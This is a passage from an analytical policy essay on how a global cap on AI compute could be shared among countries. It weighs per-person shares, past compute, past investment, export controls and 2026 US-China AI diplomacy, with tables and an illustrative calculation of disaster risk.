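If past use counted, the United States would already have used up its equal share for the next 18 years. Other countries would gain little. China's allowance would grow by about a twentieth, and India's by no more than a ninth even if India had never used an AI chip. Counting past use reduces the American allowance so much only because an equal share is far smaller than what the United States has now.

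China and India would get nearly all of their gain from dividing the cap by population. Adding a historical claim would gain them very little more and would make their demand harder for the United States to accept.

### Cumulative investment

Data on AI investment go back further than data on AI chips. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, totals private investment in AI companies since 2013.

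| | 2013–2025 (billions) | 2025 only (billions) | 2013–2025, per current resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $757.3 | $285.9 | $2,230 |
| China | $131.8 | $12.4 | $93 |
| United Kingdom | $34.1 | $5.9 | $490 |
| Canada | $19.6 | $4.3 | $470 |
| Israel | $18.5 | $3.6 | $1,850 |
| Germany | $17.2 | $3.9 | $200 |
| France | $15.6 | $4.4 | $230 |
| India | $15.4 | $4.1 | $11 |

The choice of period affects the comparison more for investment than for chips. American companies received 23 times as much investment as Chinese ones in 2025, 5.7 times as much since 2013, and 3.9 times as much from 2013 through 2024. A larger share of China's investment came in earlier years, so counting over a longer period again makes the gap look smaller.

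State funding further narrows the gap between American and Chinese AI investment. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government guidance funds, which invest public money in favoured industries, put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. American public contracts and grants for AI came to about $20.4 billion between 2013 and 2024, and European public contracts to about $3.7 billion. Adding these sums to the private totals lowers the ratio of American to Chinese investment from 5.7 to about 2.5. The result is rough because the periods differ and some of the money may be counted in both the public and private totals.

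The private totals also exclude mergers, public share offerings, and most of what large technology companies spend on data centres out of their own revenue. Epoch AI expected worldwide capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, more than all private investment in American AI companies since 2013.

The table assigns the money to the country of the company that received it, which may not be the investor's country. Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres, is backed partly by the Japanese company SoftBank and the Emirati fund MGX. Anyone claiming that investors had earned a larger share of compute would have to credit part of Stargate's funding to Japan and the United Arab Emirates.

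Cumulative investment could also determine who pays into a fund for latecomers. Similarly, a draft from the 2024 climate conference in Baku, described by Evans and Viisainen, would have divided developed countries' climate finance according to their cumulative emissions. If the 15 countries with the most private AI investment shared the cost of a $10 billion fund in proportion to that investment, the United States would pay $7.1 billion, China $1.2 billion and India about $145 million. Including state funding would lower the American payment to $6.1 billion and raise the Chinese one to $2.5 billion. China would be the second-largest contributor either way, so it has little reason to propose this measure.

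### Debt, entitlement or gift

A latecomer could describe the leaders' past investment as a debt, and some common objections to a climate debt barely apply to it. The companies that bought the chips still exist and many of the same people run them, so nobody is being held responsible for what their ancestors did. The leaders can hardly plead ignorance either, because in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that treated human extinction from AI as a serious risk. Chip companies sold about 97 percent of the compute in Epoch AI's table after that statement.

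The debt argument lacks a harm that grew as compute accumulated. Early carbon emissions clearly contributed to climate change, though it is doubtful whether the emitters were to blame, whereas for compute the blame is clear and the physical cause is doubtful. Early buyers did leave fewer chips for others when factories could not meet demand, but this happens with any scarce product and does not usually create a debt.

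Miguez and Oliveira argue that countries which grew without a limit should not impose one on latecomers. This argument doesn't depend on the earlier growth having caused harm, so it applies to compute as well. But the unrestricted period was far shorter for compute. Nearly all the growth in AI chips took place within about four years, compared with more than a century for industrial emissions. Allowing latecomers to grow faster for a few years would be a reasonable response, but giving them a permanent advantage would not.

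The leaders could interpret the same record as an entitlement. Their investors risked hundreds of billions of dollars, and without that money there would be much less AI for a treaty to divide. They could add that most of the benefit went to other people. Stanford HAI cites a finding by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators have captured only about 3 percent of the social returns from major technologies. It also cites a 2026 survey that asked American users how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The answers implied that generative AI is worth $172 billion a year to users, far more than the companies' American revenue.

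These figures show that AI companies have created a lot of value for others. But the survey covered only American users, and neither figure subtracts the risk that AI imposes on people who don't use it. The investors bought shares and chips, not a permanent right to a fraction of the world's compute. An allowance based on money spent would reward a failed start-up as much as a successful one that spent the same amount. Past investment is therefore a poor basis for dividing future allowances, even if owners who must switch off working chips deserve compensation.

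A third interpretation is that the leaders have already shared the benefit by publishing research and releasing models. A researcher in Nairobi can read the papers and download a model that cost someone else millions of dollars to train.

But the countries with the most compute have not necessarily shared the most. China leads the world in AI publications and citations, and it accounted for 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021, according to Stanford HAI. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, developers released 45 only through an online service they control and withheld the training code for 80. The most capable models were among the least transparent. If sharing reduces a country's debt, China may deserve more credit for each dollar invested than the United States.

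A free model is also of limited use to a country without the chips to run it. Stanford HAI reports that the use of generative AI rises strongly with income per person, although investment predicts it poorly. In the United States, which ranks 24th, 28 percent of people use it, compared with 61 percent in Singapore. Middle-income countries with some computing capacity have probably gained the most from downloadable models relative to what they paid.

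Another difficulty with treating open models as repayment is that people who download a powerful model can use it to find security flaws and then either fix or exploit them. A government that counted the release as a benefit to other countries would also have to count it as a risk to them.

### Kept behind by export controls

China also has a grievance that does not depend on anyone's past use of compute. TIME notes that American export controls have limited Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips since 2022. Before the controls, Nvidia supplied about 90 percent of China's AI compute market, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. China could therefore argue that its small share of compute was imposed on it and should not count against it in a treaty.

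Nvidia's sales of the H20, a weaker chip it designed for China to comply with the controls, give a rough idea of the loss. By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s for $18 billion in 2024 and 2025. Each has only about 15 percent of an H100's 8-bit computing power, so together they equal 224,000 H100-equivalents. At $25,000 each, $18 billion would have bought about 720,000 H100s. The difference is nearly 500,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $12 billion.

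The loss could be larger, since Chinese companies might have spent more if better chips had been on sale. It could also be smaller, because the H20 has good memory and is more useful for running models than its 8-bit rating suggests. Either way, it is far smaller than the trillions of dollars in the Chinese calculations of carbon debt.

The controls on chipmaking equipment may do more lasting damage, because the grievance they create will last as long as they do, while a historical claim based on chips fades within a few years. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will make a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026, and that its main chip will have about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300. Huawei's manufacturer cannot buy the advanced machines that print the densest circuits, and China will probably not make its own until after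 2030. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until then.

The United States can reply that no country has to sell a rival something that could strengthen its armed forces, and that refusing to sell takes nothing from a shared resource. The reply is strong when the concern is military use. It also explains why the United States would owe China no compensation for the controls, even if China could prove how many chips it had lost.

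Some arguments for the controls go well beyond military use, however. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, supports restricting powerful chips such as Nvidia's B30A as the best short-term way to maximise America's compute advantage. An American rule on exports to China also considers whether a sale would divert chips from American customers. IFP proposes that officials count a sale as a diversion even if it only uses factory capacity that could have made chips for Americans. This protects American buyers, which is a commercial aim.

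An American official could answer that because AI has so many uses, a general lead in it is a matter of security. That may be a good reason for the United States to keep its controls. But the same argument would justify holding a rival back indefinitely, so China could hardly accept it as a fair basis for a treaty.

China's case also has weaknesses. IFP points out that China restricts the use of American AI chips in critical infrastructure, so part of the shortage is the government's own choice. Chinese companies have also found ways around the controls, including smuggling chips and renting them abroad. Counting those chips, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that they can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The middle estimate is 14 percent of a world total of 20 million, not far below China's 17 percent share of the world's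 population, and the upper estimate is well above that share.

China's grievance over American export controls would matter most if a treaty froze each country's compute at its present level. A later American government could lift the controls, but under the treaty China would have agreed to a permanent limit. China could ask for a higher baseline to make up for this. There is a precedent in the Kyoto Protocol, which let several former communist countries, including Poland and Hungary, measure their cuts from a year before 1990 because their economies had already begun to collapse by then. An earlier base year would not help China, since every country had so few chips before the controls. Negotiators would instead have to estimate how many chips China would have bought without the controls, and the two governments would be unlikely to agree on the number.

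## What governments ask for now, and whom the claims would persuade

No government is known to have asked for a compute quota based on its population, its past use of compute or its past investment in AI. Governments that complain about unequal access to AI ask for training, money, technology and a say in the rules. They have had little reason to claim a share of a global compute cap, because no such cap exists.

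### Xi's "historical injustice"

The official language closest to the climate arguments comes from *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), a speech China's president gave to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. He asked governments to help the Global South (a loose term for developing countries) catch up in AI and to "prevent creating new historical injustice". Xi was warning about the future, although the phrase sounds like historical responsibility. He did not claim that any country owed others for the compute it had already used. According to CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI* (2026), analysts trace the warning to a familiar story in China about the consequences of falling behind in earlier technological revolutions. On that reading, the injustice is being left behind, and the remedy is access to AI, not compensation.

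Xi's offers fit that reading. Over five years, China will give developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars and set up centres for AI applications with six regional groupings, including the African Union. It will also let 30 countries use a Chinese AI system that warns of dangerous weather. Developing countries outside China have more than 5 billion people, so the offer is about one training place per million people. Xi did not offer anyone a quota of compute or ask for one for China.

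Parts of the speech could still support a claim to compute. Xi called AI an asset that "encapsulates humanity's collective wisdom". If AI is built from everyone's knowledge, everyone may have some claim to it, much as Agarwal and Narain argued that everyone has a claim to the atmosphere. But Xi used the idea only to argue for multilateral rules and help for poorer countries. He also urged governments to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which is how Chinese officials usually describe American export controls. China has therefore come much closer to making the complaint about export controls than to making any of the other claims.

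China had made similar requests before. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by more than 140 countries, on helping countries build their AI capacity. In its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, China called for more data centres and computing power, and for support to help the Global South develop and use AI. These are requests for more compute everywhere, so a government can support all of them without taking a position on how to divide a limited amount.

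At the Shanghai conference, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan were among them, according to *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese state website. The leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand spoke at the opening, as did the UN secretary-general. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), summarises their speeches together and reports a shared view that all countries should govern AI and benefit from it "on an equitable basis". The ministry does not say how to measure what is equitable. Governments did not say so in Cancún either, when they agreed on "equitable access to sustainable development".

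In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance and to steer developing countries towards Chinese technology. She thinks the offer is more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts at such organisations, because many developing countries can't afford the best American models and don't want to follow rules that others wrote. But she wants to see a broader range of members before she believes it is gaining ground. Far fewer countries founded WAICO than co-sponsored the 2024 resolution. This suggests that countries that support China's wording would not necessarily support a Chinese proposal on quotas, though it doesn't prove that the other co-sponsors distrust China, since co-sponsoring a resolution requires very little of a country.

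### India and Africa

India has the best per-person claim of any large country, yet it too has asked for access. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that capacity for AI was most lacking in the Global South, and he listed compute before talent, data and money. India hosted the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, where one working group dealt with "democratising" AI resources. The Indian government also subsidises chips for researchers and start-ups at home. A country that plans to expand quickly may not want to discuss its fair share of a cap, since that would imply accepting one.

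In a declaration in Kigali in April 2025, African governments proposed an Africa AI Fund of $60 billion, to come from public, private and charitable sources. At $25,000 for each H100-equivalent, that would buy 2.4 million, about five-sixths of what Africa would have if the world's chips in January 2026 were divided equally per person. The governments did not calculate the sum from population, and the fund would have to pay for much besides chips. Still, the sum is on the scale of what an equal per-person share would cost, though the governments did not ask for a right to any share of the world's compute.

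The South Centre, a Geneva-based policy organisation whose members are developing countries, has also focused on technology transfer and developing countries' influence over digital rules.

### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

Any serious compute cap would need the agreement of the United States and China. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments did announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for the technology, while China's State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow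 Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that the US-China dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Stan adds that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI and that the White House did not define an "incident".

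In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China AI dialogue was meant to protect both countries from AI risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. As of 17 November, that month's talks had not yet taken place, and neither government had announced who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

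Two days later, in Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that their countries should jointly guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The same day, Trump told a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders that AI had some bad elements that needed careful management, but he promised to block attempts to control or stifle it. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". The Turkish translation in Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) has "globalist" instead of "robust". The difference matters for American domestic law, but either wording would exclude an international compute cap.

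The most specific result was on military AI. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work.

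Neither government has reported any discussion of limits on compute. The only limits they dispute are those the United States imposes on China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). China's leverage in this dispute comes from minerals, not from arguments about population. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), and their trade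 truce runs until 10 January 2027.

### A developing country with the second-largest stock

China holds more AI compute than any country except the United States, and it calls itself a developing country. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina thinks that description is becoming harder to justify as China's economic power grows. In the climate talks, developing-country status legally kept China off the Annex I list. No AI treaty has such a list, and governments drafting one now would be unlikely to group the second-largest holder of compute with poor countries such as Chad.

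China has already given up part of the benefit of its developing-country status in trade. The World Trade Organization (WTO) gives developing countries "special and differential treatment", such as longer deadlines and lighter obligations. In September 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced that China would not seek any new treatment of this kind in current or future WTO negotiations. China kept the provisions it already had and still calls itself a developing country. The announcement covers only trade, so China could still ask for lighter treatment under a compute cap. But American negotiators would cite the announcement, and China would need to explain why it should get concessions on compute when it no longer seeks new ones on trade.

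China's disputed status as a developing country would weaken some claims more than others. An exemption like the one at Kyoto depends entirely on that status, as does a right to draw on a fund for developing countries. Equal shares per person don't, because the rule treats everyone alike and a rich country with few chips would gain too. If China wanted a larger allowance without a fight over its status, it would do best to argue from population. It could also follow its own example at the WTO and ask for better treatment for poorer countries while claiming none for itself. That would make China a more credible advocate for them, but it would give up a possible benefit.

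### Gains and losses

The estimates in the table come from the calculations above. They assume a cap on installed chips at the January 2026 level, except in the investment row, which assumes a $10 billion fund to which countries contribute in proportion to their past investment.

| Claim | United States | China | Other developing countries | Countries mainly worried about AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
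| Equal compute per person | Loses 94% of its allowance | Share rises from 10% to 17% | India and Africa together get 37%, at least double what they have | More countries able to train powerful models |
| Accumulated compute | Has used up 18 years of equal shares | Gains about a twentieth more | India gains at most a ninth more | A cap that the United States is less likely to join |
| Accumulated investment | Pays $6.1–7.1 billion | Pays $1.2–2.5 billion | Receive most of the money, though India pays some | Little direct effect on who can train models |
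| Exclusion by export controls | Gives up part of its lead | Gets a higher limit, or better chips | Gain little unless controls affect them too | A stronger second developer, but one with more reason to join |

### The United States

An American government would immediately reject equal shares per person, partly because of the cost. American companies also paid for the chips, and much of the allowance they lost would go to China, which Washington treats as a military rival. Supporters could answer the objection about ownership, but not the one about rivalry as long as the rule gives China more compute, because it doesn't matter to the Pentagon whether China gained its chips fairly. A treaty would also need two-thirds of the Senate, which unanimously opposed the Kyoto exemption for developing countries.

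A historical claim would be even harder for the United States to accept, because it would impose a debt as well as a smaller share. The American reply, that past computing harmed nobody, is also mostly right. Any government that wants American participation should drop the historical claim early.

The investment claim looks more promising if it leads to a fund. The American payment of $7.1 billion would equal about 2.5 percent of what private investors put into American AI companies in 2025. American officials would probably object more to the principle than to the sum, since a payment based on past investment resembles a fine for success. They could accept the same payment more easily as aid, or in exchange for inspections in the countries that receive it. They would also insist that China pay.

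The complaint that export controls are unfair would persuade hardly anyone in Washington, where officials regard the controls as a matter of security. Bessent also said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can buy with a licence, as it tries to build up its own chip industry. That supports the American view that part of the shortage is China's choice. The United States could still relax the controls if China accepted inspections or a limit on its training runs, without conceding that the controls were unfair.

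### China

Equal shares per person would help China, but an equal split with the United States would help it much more. Arms control treaties usually give rivals equal limits regardless of population. The New START treaty of 2010 allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, although the United States had more than twice as many people. If the United States and China divided their combined 82 percent of the world's AI compute equally, each would have 41 percent. China's share would quadruple, whereas equal shares per person would multiply it by only 1.7. The United States would lose 43 percent of its share instead of 94 percent.

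The United States and China would therefore both prefer parity to a division by population, and the only current talks are between those two. The per-person argument would be most useful to China in a larger forum such as the UN, where it needs other developing countries' votes. In a private negotiation with the United States, China could do better by arguing that two great powers deserve equal limits. Xi's call for "respect, fairness and reciprocity" in relations with the United States fits that argument.

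Neither rule would help China much unless it could buy foreign chips to use its allowance, or the machines to make better chips at home, so the grievance over export controls matters more to China than any formula. A Chinese government would probably refuse a cap while the controls remained, because the cap would add a second limit to the one the controls already impose.

China would gain almost nothing from counting past compute, and it would have to pay into a fund based on past investment. Chinese officials would object that this investment built an industry in a country that started late, and that China should not have to pay on the same terms as the United States. The difference in income per person gives the objection some force, but the objection also reopens the dispute about China's status.

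China might also come to want a cap for its own safety. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in DigiChina's collection that Xi's Shanghai speech contains his first known mention of the risk of losing control of AI. She doubts that this shows concern about the dangers that AI safety researchers emphasise, since Chinese officials use "control" for several things, including political control. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group links the new emphasis to China's progress, saying that safety seemed a distant problem to Chinese officials while their models lagged. If Lu is right, China will take a cap more seriously as it catches up, but catching up will also weaken its claim to a larger allowance.

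### Other developing countries

India and most African countries would gain more from equal shares per person than from anything else on the list. Their main objection would be that an allowance is of little use without money for chips, so they would also want the right to sell their allowance or a fund to help pay for the chips. Smaller countries might suspect that the largest developing countries would do the negotiating and take most of the benefit.

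The interests of smaller countries differ a good deal, even among the founders of WAICO. Dividing the chips that existed in January 2026 equally among people would give each country about 1,810 H100-equivalents per million people. Indonesia would get about 516,000, ten times the American quota of 2025. Kazakhstan, with about 21 million people, would get about 38,000, less than that quota. Kazakhstan would therefore do better if every country had the same allowance, and less populous countries would have even more reason to prefer this. Since each state has one vote in the General Assembly, a per-person rule could lose there despite benefiting most of the world's population. Equal cumulative emissions divided the BASIC countries in a similar way.

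Malaysia would object for a different reason. A per-person rule that counted chips by location would threaten its data centres. Malaysian officials could also complain about losing customers because of a quarrel between two larger countries, since the American export controls of November 2026 cover foreign data centres that rent to Chinese companies. This would give them common ground with China on export controls, though not on how to divide a cap.

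A fund based on past investment should appeal to poor countries, because it brings money they can use for training, electricity or chips. India would object to contributing $145 million while receiving aid from the same fund. An income threshold like the one in the Greenhouse Development Rights framework would solve that problem. A claim based on accumulated compute offers little by comparison, and pressing for it could drive away the United States, whose companies own most of the chips other countries want.

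The greatest danger for these countries is a deal between the United States and China that leaves them out. Parity between the two would leave everyone else with the remaining 18 percent, and both would have reason to keep it that way.

### Countries mainly worried about AI risk

Some governments with no leading AI developer may want a cap chiefly because they fear a disaster. They would judge each claim by its effect on that risk. A cap is meant to limit how many people can build dangerous systems, but equal shares per person would raise the allowances of countries that are behind and so add developers who can build them.

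Suppose, for illustration, that each country able to train the most powerful models has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a disaster. With three such countries, the yearly risk is about 3 percent. With 60, roughly the number whose equal shares would be large enough to train such models, it is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 percent. This calculation overstates the risk because it assumes that the countries' risks are independent and that every country uses its allowance for training, but no plausible correction would make 60 developers as safe as three.

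The reply is that a cap does no good if countries refuse to join it, and a fair allowance may be the price of their joining. Let *p* be the yearly risk from a country that has a full allowance and accepts inspections. Let *q* be the risk if it builds powerful AI outside the treaty, and *s* the chance that it will do so if it doesn't get the allowance. Giving it the allowance reduces the total risk when

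*p* < *s* × *q*

If *p* is 1 percent and *q* is 5 percent, the allowance is worth granting when the country is more than 20 percent likely to go ahead on its own.

For China, *s* is close to 1. It already has models near the best American ones and makes its own chips, so a cap without China would leave a powerful developer free of inspection. The reply is therefore strong for China but weak for a country that can't make advanced chips, because treaty members could refuse to sell it any, as the MIRI draft proposes. African countries have the best claim to more compute but the least ability to threaten anyone by staying out, while China has a weaker claim but could make the agreement fail.

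Countries without chips have one source of leverage, their territory. A company that wanted to escape the cap could build its data centre in a country that hadn't joined, if it could smuggle in the chips. A treaty would therefore need cooperation from nearly every country with enough electricity to host a data centre. Those countries could ask for something in return for promising not to host secret data centres, but other governments could offer them money or access to AI services instead of an allowance for training.

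Risk-minded governments could accept most of the other claims on similar terms. They could support a fund based on past investment if it paid for things like clinics and schools that use AI rather than training clusters. They would have no reason to support a claim based on accumulated compute, which is a poor measure of danger. They would be torn on export controls, because lifting them would speed up the second-strongest developer, but keeping them gives China a reason to refuse any cap. The formula suggests relaxing the controls only in exchange for inspections, since better chips without inspections would raise *q* and leave China outside.

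The same governments could support equal shares per person for compute that serves the public. India could then run models for its schools and hospitals on a large stock of chips while the limit on training stayed the same. Indian officials might answer that this lets them use AI but not build it, and that the countries already building it wrote the rule. A vote on which models get trained would meet part of that objection, but the rest would remain as long as only a few countries could train the most powerful models.
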